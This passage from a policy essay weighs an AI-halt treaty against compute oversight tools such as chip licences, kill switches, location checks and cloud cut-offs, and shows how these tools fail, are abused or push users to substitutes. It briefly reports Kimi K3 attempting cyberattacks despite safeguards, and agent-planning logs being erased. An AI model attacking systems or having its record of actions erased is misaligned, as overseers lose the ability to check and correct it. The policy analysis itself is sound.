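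Their own treaty includes a more limited version. A state could attack a forbidden project only as a last resort, normally after trying measures such as sanctions. It would have to explain the attack publicly and stop once the threat was gone. Other members would agree not to retaliate. But the Executive Council, which would review each attack, again decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

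Barnett lists a lack of credible enforcement as one way the regime could fail, but argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably also act against others. It is plausible that they would impose sanctions, but much less plausible that they would bomb a nuclear power. Force is better suited to backing up an inspection system than to replacing one, because inspectors can at least establish whether a suspected project exists.

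### The case against the regime

A long halt would give up any benefits of better general-purpose models, and Scher and colleagues concede that it would also impose costs on industry and financial markets. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think the sacrifice is worthwhile even if the chance of extinction is "only" 10%, but the case for a halt also depends on how much it would reduce that chance. A halt that failed after three years because methods had improved would have caused large losses and left the world with better chips in more places. A reader who puts the risk far below 10% has reason to prefer a policy that sacrifices less, such as testing models before release.

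There is also little evidence for any particular threshold. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and they treat their numbers as guesses. They chose 10²⁴ partly to leave a margin for better methods, but by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that level without a catastrophe. A low threshold will therefore forbid many harmless models, though a high one may permit a dangerous model. Both plans would adjust the threshold as tests reveal more. This is the only reasonable approach, but it requires regulators to recognise danger in time.

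The treaty's threshold is low enough that inspections would be intrusive. The American remote-access rule of November 2026 sets a threshold equivalent to about 760 H100s, nearly 50 times the treaty's. A university with three ordinary AI servers could come under international monitoring, and some of its researchers might have to explain their work to foreign officials. Baker and colleagues avoid most of this by covering only data centres with thousands of chips or more, although efficiency gains will make it riskier each year to exempt smaller ones.

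The last objection is that the treaty would give the United States and China too much control. They could amend it without the consent of any other member. A country that withdrew would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, and would still face attack if it tried to build a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave the most powerful technology in history in the hands of one to ten people. The comparison with an unrestrained race is fair, but it does not show that two governments need so much control. Adding members to the council would give other countries a say, but under the draft's consensus rule each new member could also veto inspections.

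## How oversight tools create new risks and drive users away

The treaty to halt AI development would give one international body a register of every large AI cluster in its member states. A chip-tracking service or a hardware licence would likewise give one organisation information about many others or power over them. Even when such a tool addresses a real danger, intruders can take it over, officials can misuse it, and the people it covers can move to suppliers beyond its reach.

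### What happens when the tool fails

The damage depends on whether a tool watches, limits or disables, and there are real cases of each kind of failure.

American law requires telephone companies to maintain systems for court-approved wiretaps. In 2024 Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China, compromised those systems at AT&T and Verizon, as the security executive Michael Bell told Security Magazine. That December, American officials advised people to use encrypted messaging, which is also much harder for the police to tap. In February 2026, the FBI found unusual activity on the networks it uses to manage its own wiretaps. Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports that the affected system held surveillance data and personal information about people under investigation. The intruders could learn about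 many people at once without breaking into anyone's phone.

A tool that limits use can do harm even when no one breaks into it. In December 2018 a certificate expired in software that the Swedish company Ericsson had supplied to O2, a British mobile operator. The about 32 million people who relied on O2's network lost mobile data for most of a day.

Expiring licences for AI chips would carry the same risk. Suppose a million chips hold 30-day licences, each chip renews on its last day, and the renewal dates are evenly spread. If the licensing service failed for three days, about 100,000 chips would stop or slow down. With one-day licences, all of them would. Short licences let an authority act quickly against a smuggler, who could otherwise use a stolen chip for up to a month, but they leave little time to repair the service. Letting chips renew a week early would prevent most accidental stoppages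 under the 30-day scheme, but it would not help if an intruder controlled the licensing service.

The power to disable devices is the most dangerous one for an oversight tool to lose to attackers. Stryker, an American medical technology company, had a device-management system for ordinary purposes such as wiping lost laptops. On 11 March 2026 attackers used it against the company. *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices* (McCann, 2026) reports that they are believed to have erased thousands of Stryker's devices. The attackers claimed to have erased more than 200,000 and to have forced Stryker to close offices in 79 countries. *Agency Asks Companies to Secure Microsoft Tool After Stryker Cyberattack* (Rebolledo, 2026) reports that some patients' surgeries were delayed, although Stryker said the attack had not affected its connected medical products.

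Stryker's system covered one company. A remote off switch for AI chips would cover thousands, including some that run services for hospitals and banks.

### The dispute over kill switches and backdoors

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. CSIS reports that the regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could track users or be disabled remotely. China wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, so its suspicion is poor evidence that a backdoor existed.

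Nvidia denied in both English and Chinese that its GPUs have backdoors or kill switches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The English statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, was also aimed at Washington. It argues that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" because it creates a single point of failure that the user cannot remove. Its main example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device the US government introduced in 1993 that let officials read encrypted messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the government abandoned it.

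Nvidia's argument against kill switches is strong, and the Stryker attack has since strengthened it. But it does not apply to the Chip Security Act, which would require neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. The CAIS Action Fund replies that the chip's owner could control the location-check software, which would have no access to the owner's data. A chip moved to a forbidden country would keep working as before. The Clipper Chip, by contrast, was meant to let officials read private messages.

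Buyers still have some reason to worry about future requirements. According to CSIS, the original bill would have had the government study further mechanisms, including ways to throttle a chip's performance, and let it require them within two years. A June 2026 amendment by Huizenga (2026) also begins with a study, which would cover mechanisms that could reveal whether a chip has been diverted or illegally "accessed". Detecting illegal access would take more monitoring than checking a chip's location. The clause ruling out a kill switch governs only how officials and courts read this Act, so Congress could still require one in a later law.

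Location data is also sensitive. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, warns that a tracking system could reveal sensitive sites to America's adversaries. The CAIS Action Fund answers that a timing check locates a chip only to within about 50 miles, and that companies would keep the data to themselves unless they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The first answer is stronger, because a thief would learn little from a 50-mile circle, while a company's database can be stolen just as a government's can. A central register would need closer protection because it might list exact addresses.

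Nvidia's position has since changed. In 2025 it considered optional software that customers control acceptable, in contrast to hardwired controls. On 30 November 2026 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out its chips must use Fleet Intelligence, which verifies the identity and location of chips for BIS audits. The announcement came a day before Nvidia faced Congress over reports that its most advanced chips had reached China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

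The software is no longer optional for these customers, though Nvidia has not announced that it can disable chips with it. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips, fewer than the 136,000 processors that Megaspeed alone had imported by November 2025. The arrangement also has the seller monitor its own customers, which is the conflict of interest that CSET's researchers wanted to avoid.

### Surveillance, favours and punishment

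A government can misuse even an oversight tool that works perfectly. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court and that only Khan had been disconnected.

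Even if Microsoft's version of events is correct, an American political decision cost a foreign official at an institution in the Netherlands his access to the tools he needed for work. Khan could challenge the sanctions in the United States, but that takes far longer than closing an account. The court announced in October 2025 that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

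Other forms of abuse are harder to see. The US Treasury's searches of SWIFT's records stayed secret from bank customers for about five years. Favouritism is another risk. When the White House approved the first users of GPT-5.6, it gave them a head start over their competitors. The choice may have been sensible, but outsiders could not check because the government had published no criteria.

Proposals to prevent such abuse usually combine several safeguards, which differ a good deal in strength.

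Narrow legal triggers work if an outsider can tell whether the condition has been met. The 2010 agreement on SWIFT data is a good example because it limits use of the data to terrorism cases and has Europol check requests for it. "National security" is much too broad to restrain anyone by itself. A failed location check or a specified test result would be a better trigger.

An independent operator has less reason to protect sales or please an agency, but it still holds all the data and has to obey the government of the country where it is based.

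**Requiring several approvals** makes a stolen account less useful. After the Stryker attack, CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, told organisations to secure their device-management systems, including by requiring more than one administrator to approve high-impact actions, according to AABB's *CISA Urges Stronger Endpoint Security Controls Following Cyberattack on Stryker* (2026). Suppose ten administrators each have an independent 1% chance of losing control of their account in a given year. An intruder then has a 9.6% chance of getting at least one account, but only a 0.4% chance of getting two or more. The benefit is smaller if one flaw exposes all ten accounts.

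Requiring approvals also causes delays. If each of three required officials can be reached within an hour 95% of the time, an urgent order will fail to go out within the hour 14% of the time. The number of approvals should therefore depend on whose machines the order affects. One person at an AI developer should be able to stop the developer's own model, since stopping it by mistake does little harm. Disabling other people's chips should require approval from several people, preferably from different organisations.

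Investigators can use logs to establish who gave an order, but only if the logs survive. When OpenAI replaced its failed package service in July 2026, it erased the messages that would have shown what its agents were planning. Someone with a duty to read the logs should therefore keep a copy elsewhere.

**Courts** can correct a decision quickly when the facts are simple, but they often act too late. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. In June 2026, by contrast, the US government lifted its order on Anthropic's models before any court had ruled on whether the order was legal.

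**Expiry dates** help with this because a restriction ends unless the government can justify it again, but renewal can become a formality. The main American law on foreign surveillance has had an expiry date since 2008, and Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. An emergency order that lapsed after two or three weeks unless a judge extended it would be a stronger version, because the government could act immediately but would still have to prove its case. That makes it the most useful safeguard for powers to disable, while outside checks on each search matter more for powers to watch.

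### When users build a substitute

Suppose a company would lose $500 million if a foreign government cut it off from its cloud provider, and that keeping a working alternative would cost $10 million a year. If p is the yearly chance of being cut off, L the loss and C the yearly cost of the alternative, the alternative pays for itself when

p × L > C.

Here the break-even chance is 2%. A company that puts the chance at 0.5% expects to lose $2.5 million a year and stays. If it then sees the government cut off a similar company and raises its estimate to 5%, its expected loss rises to $25 million a year and it has good reason to leave. The government may not notice that it has lost this customer, because it never threatened the company. Each departure also makes the next one cheaper, because more users share the cost of the alternative.

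States will often pay more than this calculation suggests, since they also value independence. Russia and China, like Europe, paid for alternatives to GPS, at a combined cost that Woodward and Rogoyski put at tens of billions of dollars. But money cannot always buy a substitute in time. ASML still has no rival in EUV lithography, whereas knowledge of encryption spread so easily in the 1990s that American export controls on it had largely collapsed by 2000.

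A limited cut-off can also warn its target and give it time to prepare for a larger one. In 2014 Visa and Mastercard stopped serving several Russian banks because of American sanctions, and Russia built a domestic system for processing card payments. When both companies left Russia in 2022, their Russian-issued cards stopped working abroad but still worked in Russian shops because the domestic system processed those payments.

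**Payments** outside the dollar are growing from a low base. China's CIPS, which clears payments in yuan, handled about 175 trillion yuan in 2024, 43% more than in the previous year. That is roughly $100 billion per working day, a twentieth of what CHIPS handled in 2025. Russian officials say that nearly all trade with China is now in roubles and yuan, so control of dollar clearing gives the US little direct power over it. Elsewhere the dollar has kept its position. The yuan's share of payments on SWIFT fell from a record 4.7% in July 2024 to under 3% in May 2026. Part of that fall may be due to payments moving to channels outside SWIFT, in which case the US has lost information about those payments as well as leverage over them.

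**Chinese AI chips** have taken sales from American ones but have not matched their performance. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, though some analysts estimated several times more. Transformer reported later in 2025 that Huawei remained far behind in quality and scale, and that China hoped to triple its output of AI chips in 2026. Chinese buyers also paid up to twice the manufacturer's price for smuggled Nvidia chips, which suggests that domestic chips were worse or scarcer.

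Washington also gains little from threatening to withhold the H200, since Nvidia has stopped shipping it to China despite having American approval. Washington still influences what Chinese companies can manufacture, because they lack EUV machines and enough high-bandwidth memory. American controls are only part of the reason for China's shift to domestic chips, as Beijing was already subsidising them and discouraging purchases of foreign ones. CSIS notes that Beijing has used the controls to justify the subsidies.

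American companies still control most of the European cloud market, including some services sold as European. Synergy Research Group estimated in July 2025 that European providers had about 15% of their home market, a share that had barely moved since 2022, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 70%. Amazon opened a separate "European Sovereign Cloud" in Germany in January 2026, with European staff and management. This separation should help if the connection to the United States fails, but Amazon still owns the service. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French consent. The International Criminal Court found that moving one office's email to another provider is manageable, but a large bank needs years to move its databases and programs.

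Customers can avoid oversight fastest by switching to **open-weight models**, which they can run without the developer's permission. A joint British and American assessment in July 2026, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarise, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in a widely used piece of browser software. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, against 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. But it never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice, which the best closed models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In the 32-step simulated attack described earlier, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models.

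The gap matters to a cyber-defence agency, but much less to a company that wants a model to summarise contracts. The US government has already lost much of its leverage over such customers. China has gained only limited leverage, because Beijing could stop its companies from publishing future models, but nobody can recall the ones that customers have already downloaded. This also makes open-weight models the hardest case for safety. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests, and nobody can monitor the downloaded copies.

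### Many suppliers or few

As with the second hub in the star network, extra suppliers make outages less harmful but weaken oversight. Suppose a regulator relies on cloud providers to turn away a dangerous customer, and each provider does so 95% of the time. The customer gets in 5% of the time if there is only one provider, but about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰) if there are ten independent providers and the customer tries them all. But with ten providers, the failure of one affects a tenth of users instead of all of them.

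Oversight conflicts less with resilience when all the suppliers follow the same rules. Ten cloud companies under one law can back one another up, share reports about suspicious customers and answer to the same regulator. TSMC's foreign factories make chip production less vulnerable to an earthquake in Taiwan without removing it from American export law. Neither arrangement helps a customer whose main fear is the US government. Oversight is compatible with resilience against accidents, but foreign governments increasingly want resilience against the overseer, which oversight rules out.

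Researchers disagree about how to weigh oversight against the risks of dependence. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the halt treaty, put oversight first and would concentrate AI chips in fewer places, while Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent countries to diversify.

The CAIS Action Fund argues that better monitoring could keep customers. If the United States cannot tell where its chips go, it has to choose between blocking sales to whole regions and tolerating smuggling. Location checks would let it sell more to countries it trusts. The argument is plausible for a company in Malaysia, which now needs an American licence and might gladly accept a location check to get one faster. It is less convincing for a government that objects to American tracking on principle.

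CSIS fears that mandatory tracking would drive buyers away. It cites the F-35 fighter jet, which some European governments have reconsidered partly because they worry about American control of its software. It proposes an independent technical review before any mandate, and faster access to American technology for buyers who volunteer for verification. Hoefer would not change the hardware and would instead scrutinize buyers and resellers more closely. Voluntary checks would drive away fewer customers, but smugglers would not volunteer, so BIS would still have to investigate everyone who declined.

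A workable compromise would allow more monitoring of chips but less power to disable them. A coarse location check reveals little if its data leaks, and the chip keeps working if the checking service fails. Remote shutdown can fail in much more harmful ways and gives buyers a much stronger reason to look for other suppliers. Governments could also promise not to bargain with safety controls in trade disputes, since Washington and Beijing both bargained with security controls in 2025. Requiring allied governments to consent before a cut-off would make the promise more credible but would slow the response to a real emergency.
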